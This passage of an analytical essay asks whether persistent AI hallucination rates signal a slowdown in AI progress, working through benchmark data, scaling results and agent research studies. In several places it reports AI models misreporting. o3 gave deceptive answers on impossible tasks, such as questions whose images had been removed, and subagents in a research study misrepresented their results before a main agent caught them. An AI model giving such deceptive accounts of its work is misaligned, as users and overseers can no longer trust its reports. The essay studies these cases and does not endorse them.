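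In closed-book testing on AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's wrong answers rose from 30% of all questions with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 49% with GPT-5. Over almost the same months, the best ECI score rose by 7 points. Wrong answers then fell to at most about 21% with Astra, while the best ECI score rose by another 17 points. The error rate was therefore a poor gauge of general capability, which rose throughout. Accuracy rose fairly steadily and would have been a better gauge.

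A composite index can't settle the question alone, because it may include tests of factual recall, as Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index does with AA-Omniscience. Avoiding hallucination has a 5% weight in that index. If the firm scores this part as 100 minus the hallucination rate, cutting the rate from 86% to 36% would add only 2.5 points to the index. The overlap is small, but it means the index is not independent evidence.

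FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 avoid this problem because they don't test remembered facts. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover.

| Measure | Earlier best score | Best score in September 2026 | Difference in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% | 50 problems at first, a corrected set of 43 later |
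| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% | None in the harness that ARC Prize uses for comparison |

The FrontierMath scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes Epoch's correction, which addressed errors in 42% of problems across all of FrontierMath. Faulty answers may have hidden some early successes, and the two scores are not strictly comparable. The set also shrank by seven problems, but if Astra had failed all seven, it would still have solved 42 of 50, or 84%.

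The choice of harness, the program that connects a model to the games, matters more for ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long inputs, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The score comparable to the 0.5% from March is 62.7%, because the 99.9% also reflects the improvement in the harness. A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is still very large.

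### Diminishing returns without a slowdown

Marcus's phrase "diminishing returns" can be accurate even when progress isn't slowing. If each point on an index costs twice as much as it did a year ago, and developers spend twice as much, the index rises at the same speed. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that found roughly this combination. Progress had accelerated, but each unit of it cost more. Rising costs may eventually slow progress, but they don't show that it has already slowed.

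The clearest claim of an acceleration concerns Anthropic. According to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR estimated that the company's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR also guessed that AI itself caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because much of the data is private. Naam, a technology writer who doubts that AI will soon improve itself explosively, notes that Anthropic was also behind the leaders. A company that is catching up can accelerate without the frontier moving any faster.

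### Why mathematics can advance while errors remain

A model that is usually wrong can be very useful if something reliable checks its answers. Suppose it solves a certain problem in 5% of attempts. Someone who accepts its first answer will be misled 19 times out of 20. With a perfect checker, the model can try 60 times, and the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{60} \approx 0.95$$

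The checker discards all the wrong answers. The model's error rate hasn't changed, but the user now almost always gets a correct answer and never sees a false one. (This assumes independent attempts. If the problem is simply beyond the model, trying again won't help.)

The quality of the checker matters a great deal. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that are right and $f$ the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and suppose it accepts every right one. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

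$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

| Wrong answers the checker accepts | Accepted answers that are right, if $p$ = 5% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% (no check) | 5% |

Even when a checker catches nine errors in ten, about two-thirds of the answers it accepts here are still wrong. A program can check formal proofs and almost never accept an invalid one, but a reader who checks a historical essay for plausibility will miss far more errors.

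Checkers also help in training, because reinforcement learning can reward a model for every solution that passes. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam) expects superhuman performance first in fields such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, where machines can produce unlimited training problems and grade the answers without waiting for people or experiments. Nobody can reliably grade most claims about history that easily, or judge that easily whether a research question is worth a year's work. AI can therefore progress rapidly in mathematics and slowly elsewhere, and the scores above are weaker evidence about unchecked work than about capability in general.

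OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts contain work of both kinds. In October 2026 the company published 722 of them, all written by an unreleased model, with its post *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every logical step. The number of false starts the model made before reaching such a proof hardly matters. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, because Lean only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement.

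The manuscripts without formal proofs need conventional review. OpenAI warned that these results could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), so the 722 papers can't all be counted as established theorems. A model's tendency to state false things confidently is a serious practical limit for the unformalised results, because an expert can take weeks to find a subtle error in a long proof.

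### Research that no program can grade

According to Noahpinion, the writer Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research is similar enough to mathematics that it could see the same sudden improvement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against the comparison, at least for models available in mid-2026.

They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The second was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that differ from the data it was trained on. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments on graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results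 as if reviewing them for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the study, 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, which did not happen. But the researchers who ran the study rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

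False statements played a surprisingly small part in this. The researchers found five cases in which a subagent, which handled part of the work for the main agent, hallucinated or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents, and it caught all five before the final draft. In another case, a new experiment seemed to overturn the table paper's main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake.

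Poor judgment did more damage. The agent working on tables tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours and never changed course in the remaining 110 hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both relied mainly on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

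One failure is harder to classify. The table agent tested a few signals inside the model without success, then concluded that no useful signal existed there. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". A broad definition of hallucination would include it, since the agent presented an unsupported claim as a finding. But the agent's mistake was drawing too strong a conclusion from accurate results, so better recall would not have helped.

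Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. In mathematics a model can easily discard a failed proof and try something else, but these agents kept revising the same paper. It is also unclear how good the AI reviewer was. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have rejected them too.

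Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Their evidence is limited to two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team had also publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement was near, which they disclose as a possible bias. The results show that strong engineering doesn't guarantee good research, but not how fast research ability was improving, because there is no earlier round of the same test to compare them with. The closest comparison is a pair of pilot runs in which the same model did worse without reasoning.

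### OpenAI's research tasks and the 15-minute horizon

Naam's evidence does cover several months, from January to July 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often the company's agents completed real research tasks, grouped by how long a person would need. From this, Naam estimated an 80% time horizon of roughly 15 minutes over the whole period, with July about the same as the average. Even on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without human help only 86% of the time.

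He compared this with forecasts based on benchmarks. Epoch's rule of thumb is that METR's time horizon doubles with every five ECI points, which implies an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for Astra. Those are 16 and 44 times the 15 minutes he found inside OpenAI.

Part of this gap comes from how the two kinds of task are timed. METR times skilled people who may be new to the problem, and Naam notes that a specialist is sometimes up to ten times faster. A 4-hour task in METR's set might then take a specialist at OpenAI only 24 minutes, which would account for most of the 16-fold gap. In November he put the gap at 33 times for OpenAI, with an adjusted horizon of 16 minutes, and 41 times for Google, with a horizon of about 9 minutes. A tenfold difference in speed leaves much of these larger gaps unexplained. Messy instructions and unclear goals, which benchmarks tend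 to leave out, probably explain some of the rest.

The flat horizon is weaker evidence of a stall than it looks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that success rates in the September data generally rose between January and July at several difficulty levels. OpenAI's November update to *Research acceleration* (2026) reported much larger gains on long tasks.

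| Time a person would need | Completed by agents alone, March | Completed by agents alone, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These gains are compatible with a short 80% horizon because, as in METR's data, the agents complete many long tasks but still fail some short ones. They did far better on long tasks than they would have with a constant chance of failure per minute. In that case, an agent with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would complete about 19% of 2-hour tasks, 4% of 4-hour tasks, and fewer of anything longer.

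Neither series follows a fixed set of tasks. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work, which would hide progress. They may also learn which jobs the agents do well and delegate more of those, which would exaggerate it. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation could explain part of the rise. Naam's November post no longer describes the horizon as flat, but says it grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts had implied. This shortfall is a good reason to doubt those forecasts, but it is not evidence that progress has slowed.

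OpenAI doesn't publish a breakdown of failures by cause, but the results by type of work give some indication. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but at only 29% of jobs building environments for training and evaluation and 25% of jobs writing code for running models. If factual errors were the main obstacle, one might expect technical questions to have one of the lowest success rates. The comparison is rough because answering a question may take less time than building an environment.

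It also complicates the division between checkable and uncheckable work. Code is easier to check than most writing, yet the two weakest results involve software. Tests can confirm that a program runs without showing that it is efficient, maintainable or what the team needed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that the agents struggle with research judgment, planning experiments and software quality. Work that appears finished can also contain mistakes that are laborious to correct. Some of those mistakes may well be false statements about the work itself, so factual error could contribute to these weaknesses, but there is little sign that it is the main cause.

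### What persistent errors do limit

The critics are right about work that nobody checks. The subagents' false results did no harm in the research experiment because the main agent was instructed to look for them. A Lean proof is similarly safe to use because software checks it. Without such a check, a more capable model can be harder to supervise, because its remaining mistakes are more plausible and therefore harder to spot.

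These errors don't show a general slowdown, because they are only one measure of AI progress. Error rates and capability have moved in opposite directions for months at a time, and scores on mathematics and unfamiliar games rose steeply while models still hallucinated. Marcus was right in 2023 that hallucinations would outlast Hoffman's three months, and in January 2026 that models still couldn't be trusted. But anyone who had predicted little further progress from either fact would have been badly wrong about the following months.

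None of this refutes LeCun's claim about a ceiling, because scores from 2024 to 2026 can't show where an approach will eventually stop. Models may well never become reliable enough to work alone in some kinds of research, law or medicine. But a critic who thinks so has to identify that work and show that performance on it has levelled off, which a high hallucination rate on a closed-book test can't do.

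## What evidence would separate a slowdown from a change in technical approach?

Evidence that error rates had levelled off would not establish the cause. Researchers might be running out of ways to reduce errors, or they might be working on something else.

### Three explanations for a stalled error rate

If closed-book errors have stopped falling, one possible explanation is a slowdown, meaning a lasting fall in the rate at which general capability improves. Bigger models, better data and more reinforcement learning would all bring less improvement than they used to, and factual accuracy would stall along with everything else.

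Another possible explanation is that developers moved money and people away from pretraining, where a model picks up most of its facts, and towards reasoning, programming and tool use. Recall would then stall because few people were trying to improve it. This would be a change in technical approach, and general capability could keep rising.

Another possibility is that tests and rewards favour guessing. A new model may have more factual knowledge than the old one but still have a high error rate, because it guesses more often when it lacks the answer.

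| Measure | Falling returns | Shifted effort | Rewarded guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall at larger model sizes | Each doubling in size adds less than before | Still rises with size, but developers put less into size | Still rises with size |
| Errors with search off | Flat | Flat | Flat or rising until developers change the reward, then a sharp fall |
| Errors with search on | Flat | Falling | Falling less than they could, because the model guesses when a search fails |
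| Accuracy and hallucination rate | Both flat | Accuracy flat, hallucination rate could go either way | Accuracy rises while the hallucination rate stays high |
| General capability | Levels off | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |
| Use of compute | More compute for smaller gains | Moves from pretraining to post-training and experiments | No particular change |

A flat error rate with search off is consistent with all three explanations, so the figure critics cite most often is the least useful for telling them apart. General capability is the most useful, and it has kept rising. But a slowdown that began a few months ago might not show up there yet, so the other rows are also worth checking.

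Developers have already produced some of the evidence by changing how they build models and publishing error rates before and after. These natural experiments are weaker than controlled ones because a new model usually differs from the old one in several ways.

### Reasoning training and the jump in wrong answers

In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, that made more factual errors than the older o1. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports results for PersonQA, a set of questions on publicly known facts about people.

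| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

(The last column assumes that both published rates are shares of all questions, as they appear to be.)

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It said that o3 makes more claims overall, so more correct ones and more false ones, and that finding out why would take more research.

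The figures fit this description of o3. It attempted about 92% of the questions, compared with 63% for o1. Its share of right answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer has no penalty, o3 is clearly better. If a wrong answer loses one point, o1 leads by 31 to 26 per 100 questions. The two models tie when the penalty is about 0.7 points, so whether o3 was a step backwards depends on how much wrong answers matter to the user.

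OpenAI has published little about PersonQA, and Willison (2025) doubted that one internal test justified dozens of headlines about o3 hallucinating more. But o3 also gave more wrong answers than o1 on an independent test, AA-Omniscience. In Jackson and colleagues' results, o1 answered 35% of questions correctly and about 45% incorrectly, while o3 answered 38% correctly and about 54% incorrectly.

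If returns were falling, we would not expect accuracy to rise by 12 points. A shift in effort explains the results a little better, since OpenAI was training these models mainly to reason. Rewards for guessing explain them best, because o3 gave more correct answers and also declined to answer far less often.

Later results support that reading. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company gave its next reasoning model, GPT-5 thinking, tasks that it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, o3 gave a deceptive answer 87% of the time and GPT-5 thinking did so 9% of the time. The rate fell from 61% to 11% with a broken browsing tool, and from 47% to 17% on programming tasks with an obstacle.

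These tests closely resemble the training tasks, so they probably overstate how much behaviour changed on other tasks. AbstentionBench, an outside test, includes questions that models should decline to answer. GPT-5 thinking declined 53% of them and o3 declined 44%. On SimpleQA without web access, wrong answers fell only from 46% to 40%. Changing the reward evidently had a large effect on the behaviour it targeted and a modest one elsewhere.

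A model whose reasoning can be switched on and off allows a cleaner comparison, because its stored knowledge is the same in both modes. The table gives figures for five such models on AA-Omniscience, calculated from Jackson and colleagues' March 2026 results.

| Model | Right, reasoning off and on | Wrong, reasoning off and on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41% to 46% | 45% to 32% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29% to 38% | 64% to 32% |
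| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24% to 33% | 71% to 54% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23% to 34% | 37% to 42% |
| GLM-4.6 | 21% to 27% | 52% to 69% |

Reasoning raised accuracy in all five models, but it halved GPT-5.1's rate of wrong answers and raised GLM-4.6's by 17 points. So reasoning doesn't consistently make models hallucinate more. The effect probably depends on what each developer rewarded during training. The table can't show how reasoning training itself changed these models, since both settings use the same trained model.

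### A newer model that remembered less

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, which did not reason before answering. GPT-5 followed in August. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model trained with less computing power than its predecessor. This is an estimate, because OpenAI has not published the amounts.

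The two models' factual scores differ in the direction expected from a shift in effort. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 got 62.5% of SimpleQA questions right and 37.1% wrong. GPT-5 thinking, the later model, was better at most of the work that OpenAI cared about, but it got only 55% right and 40% wrong.

These scores come from separate publications, and OpenAI's results for the same model can change between them. GPT-4o's SimpleQA accuracy rose from 38.2% in February to 44% in August, and o3's rose from 49% in April to 54% in August, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the models or changed how it ran the test. A similar rise for GPT-4.5 would widen its 7.5-point lead over GPT-5, so GPT-4.5 probably is the more accurate of the two on this test.

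A comparison from a single publication makes the split between recall and reasoning plainer. OpenAI set GPT-4.5 beside o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Test | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, right | 62.5% | 15% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 37.1% | 80.3% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 38.0% | 61.0% |

o3-mini did much worse than GPT-4.5 on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, but much better on AIME, a mathematics competition. Either benchmark alone would therefore give a misleading picture of progress. Larger-scale pretraining improved factual knowledge, and reasoning training improved mathematics and programming. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose how much to spend on each.

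Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choice mostly to cost. Until about September 2024, most developers used around a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then new reasoning techniques made extra post-training far more valuable. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on the new post-training. That saving applies to benchmark performance in general, and there is no reason to expect a model with a tenth of the pretraining to state as many people's birthdays correctly.

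OpenAI could have given GPT-4.5 the same post-training, but experiments on a model that large are slow and expensive, and Epoch AI thinks competition left too little time for them. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller Claude model and saw this as "a big disaster".

A less favourable reading is that OpenAI turned to post-training because pretraining had stopped producing gains. Transformer notes that GPT-5's smaller pretraining run seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead. One test is whether GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would predict. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimated how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, using Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 to 405 billion parameters and came out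 within eight months of one another. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, scored on or slightly above that trend. If this estimate is right, pretraining was still working as expected and had merely become the more expensive way to improve. But the estimate is one blogger's extrapolation from another company's models, so it is weak evidence.

The smaller training run doesn't mean that OpenAI used less compute overall, because Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final run that produced each model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts OpenAI's total spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, and cites media reports suggesting that most of the company's 2024 compute went to experiments. Final training runs can shrink while the cost of progress rises, so a test for falling returns should compare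 gains with total research spending.

### Fewer wrong answers from about the same knowledge

Comparing Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview comes close to isolating the effect of abstention. On AA-Omniscience, their accuracy was almost the same, at 55.9% for Gemini 3 and 55.3% for Gemini 3.1, but the hallucination rate fell from 90.9% to 49.9%. The counts below are calculated from Jackson and colleagues' rates.

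| Result on 6,000 questions | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3,354 | 3,315 |
| Wrong | 2,406 | 1,339 |
| Abstained or partly right | 240 | 1,346 |

The newer model gave 39 fewer right answers and 1,067 fewer wrong ones, or about 27 fewer mistakes for each correct answer lost.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score may slightly understate its stored knowledge, since a model that abstains more often also skips some questions it would have got right. When the smaller GPT-5 model answered SimpleQA questions it had been skipping, it got only about 9% right. At that rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have scored about 57% if it had guessed on all of the roughly 1,100 extra questions it skipped. So its stored knowledge had probably changed very little.

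Accuracy stalled between these two models while the hallucination rate fell sharply, but neither trend alone is much evidence about whether AI progress was slowing. The comparison does show that Google could achieve a much lower hallucination rate than Gemini 3 Pro's 91% with that amount of knowledge. A high hallucination rate is therefore poor evidence that a developer has hit a technical limit.

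### Do larger models still recall more?

If returns to model size have run out, larger models should stop gaining knowledge. The best accuracy on AA-Omniscience barely moved in early 2026, from 56% at the start of March to 57% in late April, when Jackson and colleagues listed GPT-5.5 first. By early September, they reported 67% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the same questions, so anyone who had concluded in April that recall had stalled would have been wrong.

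This jump shows that recall could still rise a great deal. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Fable 5.1, so we can't tell whether the jump came from scale or from something else, such as better data, longer reasoning or a different architecture.

Open models give better evidence on size because their developers publish it. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models belong to one family and one generation, and the table uses Jackson and colleagues' results for five of them.

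| Parameters | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 13% | 70% | 80% |
| 9 billion | 15% | 70% | 82% |
| 27 billion | 21% | 63% | 80% |
| 122 billion | 25% | 64% | 85% |
| 397 billion | 31% | 61% | 89% |

Each doubling in size added about 3 points of accuracy up to 27 billion parameters and about 2.7 points after that, but each doubling required adding twice as many parameters as the last. The largest model answered more than twice as many questions correctly as the smallest, but its hallucination rate was slightly higher, meaning it was more likely to guess when it didn't have the answer. A developer relying on size alone would have had to make the model a hundred times bigger to reduce wrong answers from 70% to 61%.

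*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result, partly because it measures something different. It asked 25 models for short descriptions of people, places and works picked at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with three specific facts in each description. A program first checked whether each answer described the right thing, then checked the facts in the answers that passed.

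On average, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters described the wrong thing in 54.75% of the answers they attempted, and the larger proprietary models did so in 11.91%. The rate of wrong facts fell less, from about 52% to 27%. Large models nearly always recognise the subject but still get many details wrong. (The second rate overstates hallucination, because the checker also counts a fact as wrong when the model leaves it out.)

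The proprietary models are also newer than many of the small ones, and their developers don't publish their sizes. A fairer comparison is between two versions of Llama 3.1, which have the same knowledge cut-off. The rate of wrong descriptions was 44% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 11% for the 405-billion-parameter version. The rates of wrong facts were 52% and 27%, respectively. These gains are nearly the same as in the full comparison, so size probably explains much of the difference.

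### Impossible tasks and invented names

Increasing a model's size reduces some errors much more than others. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some asked for the impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others asked the model to use a software package or feature that the researchers had made up. They counted a response as a hallucination if it went along with the request, even if it also warned that something was wrong.

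| Share of requests on which models hallucinated | Up to 7 billion parameters | 14 to 32 billion | 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretically impossible tasks | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Plausible but invented entities | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Invented JavaScript and Rust packages only | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The models gave no warning with about two-thirds of their hallucinations. When a request mentioned a made-up package called dotenv-vault-lite, 16 of the 17 models treated it as real, and the largest supplied installation instructions, configuration options and a security tip. The models had room to be more cautious, since they wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses to similar requests that they could fulfil.

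A likely reason for the difference is that people often explain in textbooks and forums why certain tasks are impossible, but they rarely write that a particular package doesn't exist. To recognise a made-up name from memory, a model needs something close to a complete list of the real ones, and it has to rely on that list. A program with access to the package registry can immediately check whether a package exists, whatever the size of the model.

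The four small models are also older. They date from 2023 or 2024, while the large ones are from 2025 or 2026, so some of the apparent effect of size may come from newer training. The best-matched pair is the two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss, with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. Both hallucinated on 46% of all requests. The larger version did slightly better on impossible tasks (0.26 against 0.30) and no better on invented entities (0.80 against 0.79).

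The same two models compare differently on other tests. On AA-Omniscience, the larger model answered correctly more often (22% against 16%) but had almost the same hallucination rate (91% against 94%). On KGHaluBench, it described the wrong thing about half as often (23% against 50%). These results are compatible if a larger model stores more facts without getting much better at detecting which ones it lacks.

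### How many facts fit in a model?

Experiments on storage also suggest that model size still matters for recall. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. The models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared around 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

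A birthday is one of 365 possibilities, so it takes about 8.5 bits to store. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters would have room for over 200 million birthdays if it stored nothing else. The real number would be lower because the model also has to store the names. Today's leading models are far larger than that, so they may have room for a rare fact but lack it because it appeared too few times in their training data. Repeating such facts more often in training, for example by having a model rewrite a rare document in many different ways and training on the results, would help more than adding parameters.

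This makes a stall in recall harder to interpret. It could mean that models have no room to store more facts, that the remaining facts are too rare in the training text, or that no one has spent the money to repeat them in training. Only the first two would be limits, and a model can get around both by using a search engine.

### The same model with search on and off

If developers have shifted their effort from improving what models remember to improving how they use tools, errors should fall faster with search on than with search off. In the HalluHard conversations, search cut the hallucination rate by half for Claude Opus 4.5 and by a little under a third for GPT-5.2 with reasoning.

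Such a comparison measures what search adds at one moment. To test for a slowdown, researchers would have to repeat it on successive models with the same questions. The gap between the error rates with and without search could narrow because models recall more facts unaided, or widen because they use sources better. If both rates stopped falling, that would be some evidence of diminishing returns.

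The closest thing to a repeated test is in the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI used prompts from two public sets, LongFact and FActScore, which ask for long answers about people, places and ideas. GPT-5 thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and without browsing.

That second result counts against a simple version of the shifted-effort explanation. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 both to browse well and to hallucinate less from memory, because many customers use its models without browsing. So it was still trying to reduce closed-book errors. But GPT-5 improved far less on the short questions of AA-Omniscience.

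The form of the question may explain the difference. A model writing a biography can leave out a birthday it isn't sure of, but a model asked only for the birthday has to know the date, guess or abstain. GPT-5 may have become much better at choosing what to say without remembering much more. The tests also used different graders, and o3 itself listed and checked the claims in the long-answer test, so the factor of five is somewhat uncertain.

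### What speech recognition can and can't show

Earlier speech recognition systems relied on Gaussian mixtures, a statistical technique that represents each speech sound as a blend of bell curves. In the usual account, error rates on telephone conversations levelled off in the 2000s and then fell when researchers switched to neural networks.

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, 2012) gives comparable word error rates for three systems that transcribed the same recorded calls. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

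| System | Training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 hours | 23.6% |
| Gaussian mixtures | About 2,000 hours | 17.1% |
| Neural network | 309 hours | 16.1% |

With the same training data, the neural network removed nearly a third of the errors. By 2016, researchers at Microsoft had reduced the error rate on this standard test to about 6%, roughly the same as that of professional transcribers.

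The figures also show that Gaussian mixtures had not fully plateaued. They still improved with more data, and with about 2,000 hours of it they came within a percentage point of the neural network. But they had become an inefficient way to make progress, much as pretraining had by 2025, and neural networks had much more room to improve.

Speech recognition shows that an error rate can stall for a long time without having reached a floor. This one case can't show how often stalls end this way, because people cite it precisely because its stall ended. The comparison with language models is also imperfect. Speech researchers were mainly trying to reduce word error, so when it stalled, the field had slowed, though only temporarily. Language-model developers work on many things besides closed-book recall, so a stall in recall wouldn't by itself show that the field had slowed.

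### How far should one observation move an estimate?

Bayes' rule gives a way to turn evidence like this into a change in probability. Let $S$ be the claim that general progress is slowing and $O$ an observation. Then

$$P(S \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(O \mid S)\,P(S) + P(O \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)}$$

The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose that in April 2026 a forecaster put the probability of a slowdown at 30%. The observation is that the best closed-book accuracy rises by ten points within five months. The forecaster thinks this has a probability of 0.2 if progress is slowing and 0.6 if it isn't. After seeing the rise, the forecaster should believe in a slowdown with probability

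$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.06}{0.48} = 12.5\%$$

If the rise had not happened, the probability of a slowdown would have been about 46% under the same assumptions, because the chance of seeing no rise is 0.8 under a slowdown and 0.4 otherwise. A forecaster who would lower the estimate after a rise but not raise it after seeing no rise is using the evidence inconsistently.

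The answer depends heavily on the two likelihoods. If the rise had a probability of 0.4 under a slowdown, perhaps because developers can improve recall even when other progress is stalling, the estimate would fall only to 22%. Repeating the update for every new model would be a mistake, because Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra may both have benefited from the same new chips or published techniques, so their scores aren't independent evidence.

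The example compares a slowdown with no slowdown. It would be wrong to compare a slowdown with a change in approach, because both can happen at once. Developers may switch methods because the old one has begun to yield smaller gains, and the new one can also reach limits. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers were increasing compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months, and expected that this couldn't last much more than a year. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. If neither larger training runs nor more reasoning training had helped by then, the change in approach would have ended in a slowdown.

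Evidence of a change in approach isn't necessarily evidence against a slowdown. GPT-5's smaller training run would be about as likely if pretraining had stopped producing large gains as if pretraining still worked but post-training gave more improvement for the same money. The smaller run therefore shouldn't much change our estimate of how likely a slowdown is.

### Observations that would make a slowdown more likely

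The most informative observations are those that shifted effort and rewarded guessing would struggle to explain:

- **Recall stops rising with size.** In a new family of open models, each doubling adds much less than the 3 points or so that Qwen3.5 gained, although the developer used similar data and training for every size.
- **A much larger pretraining run brings little.** A developer discloses the compute, gives the model full post-training and still finds hardly any gain in either knowledge or reasoning. GPT-4.5 was not such a case, since it gained a lot of knowledge and had no reasoning training.
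- **Errors with search on stay flat for a year or more.** The questions and the grader have to stay the same, and the questions have to leave room for improvement.
- **Scores stall at every penalty for mistakes.** A model that abstains more will usually improve at high penalties and lose a little at low ones. If successive models gain at none of them, a change in willingness to guess can't be the reason.
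- **Unrelated skills level off together while research spending rises.** This would be the most serious sign, provided that the tests were still hard enough to show progress.

Any one of these signs could have another explanation. Recall might stop rising with model size because one developer filtered its data badly, and search errors might stay flat because the web pages themselves were wrong. If several of the signs appeared in models from more than one developer, they would be hard to explain without a slowdown. Another closed-book hallucination rate of 86% would add almost no evidence, because it would be unsurprising whether or not progress was slowing.

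## How do error rates change forecasts of AI timelines?

An AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, often comes from extending a trend until it crosses a threshold. Even a forecaster who sees no sign of a slowdown has to decide how reliable an AI system must be to meet that threshold. With METR's time horizon, the threshold includes a success rate, and a model's 80% horizon is several times shorter than its 50% horizon. The effect of errors also depends on the event being forecast. An AI that replaces programmers can test its own work, while one that replaces every kind of office worker has to be right about many things that nobody can easily check. Persistent errors might also be a reason to expect the trend itself to grow more slowly.

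### How reliable does an automated coder have to be?

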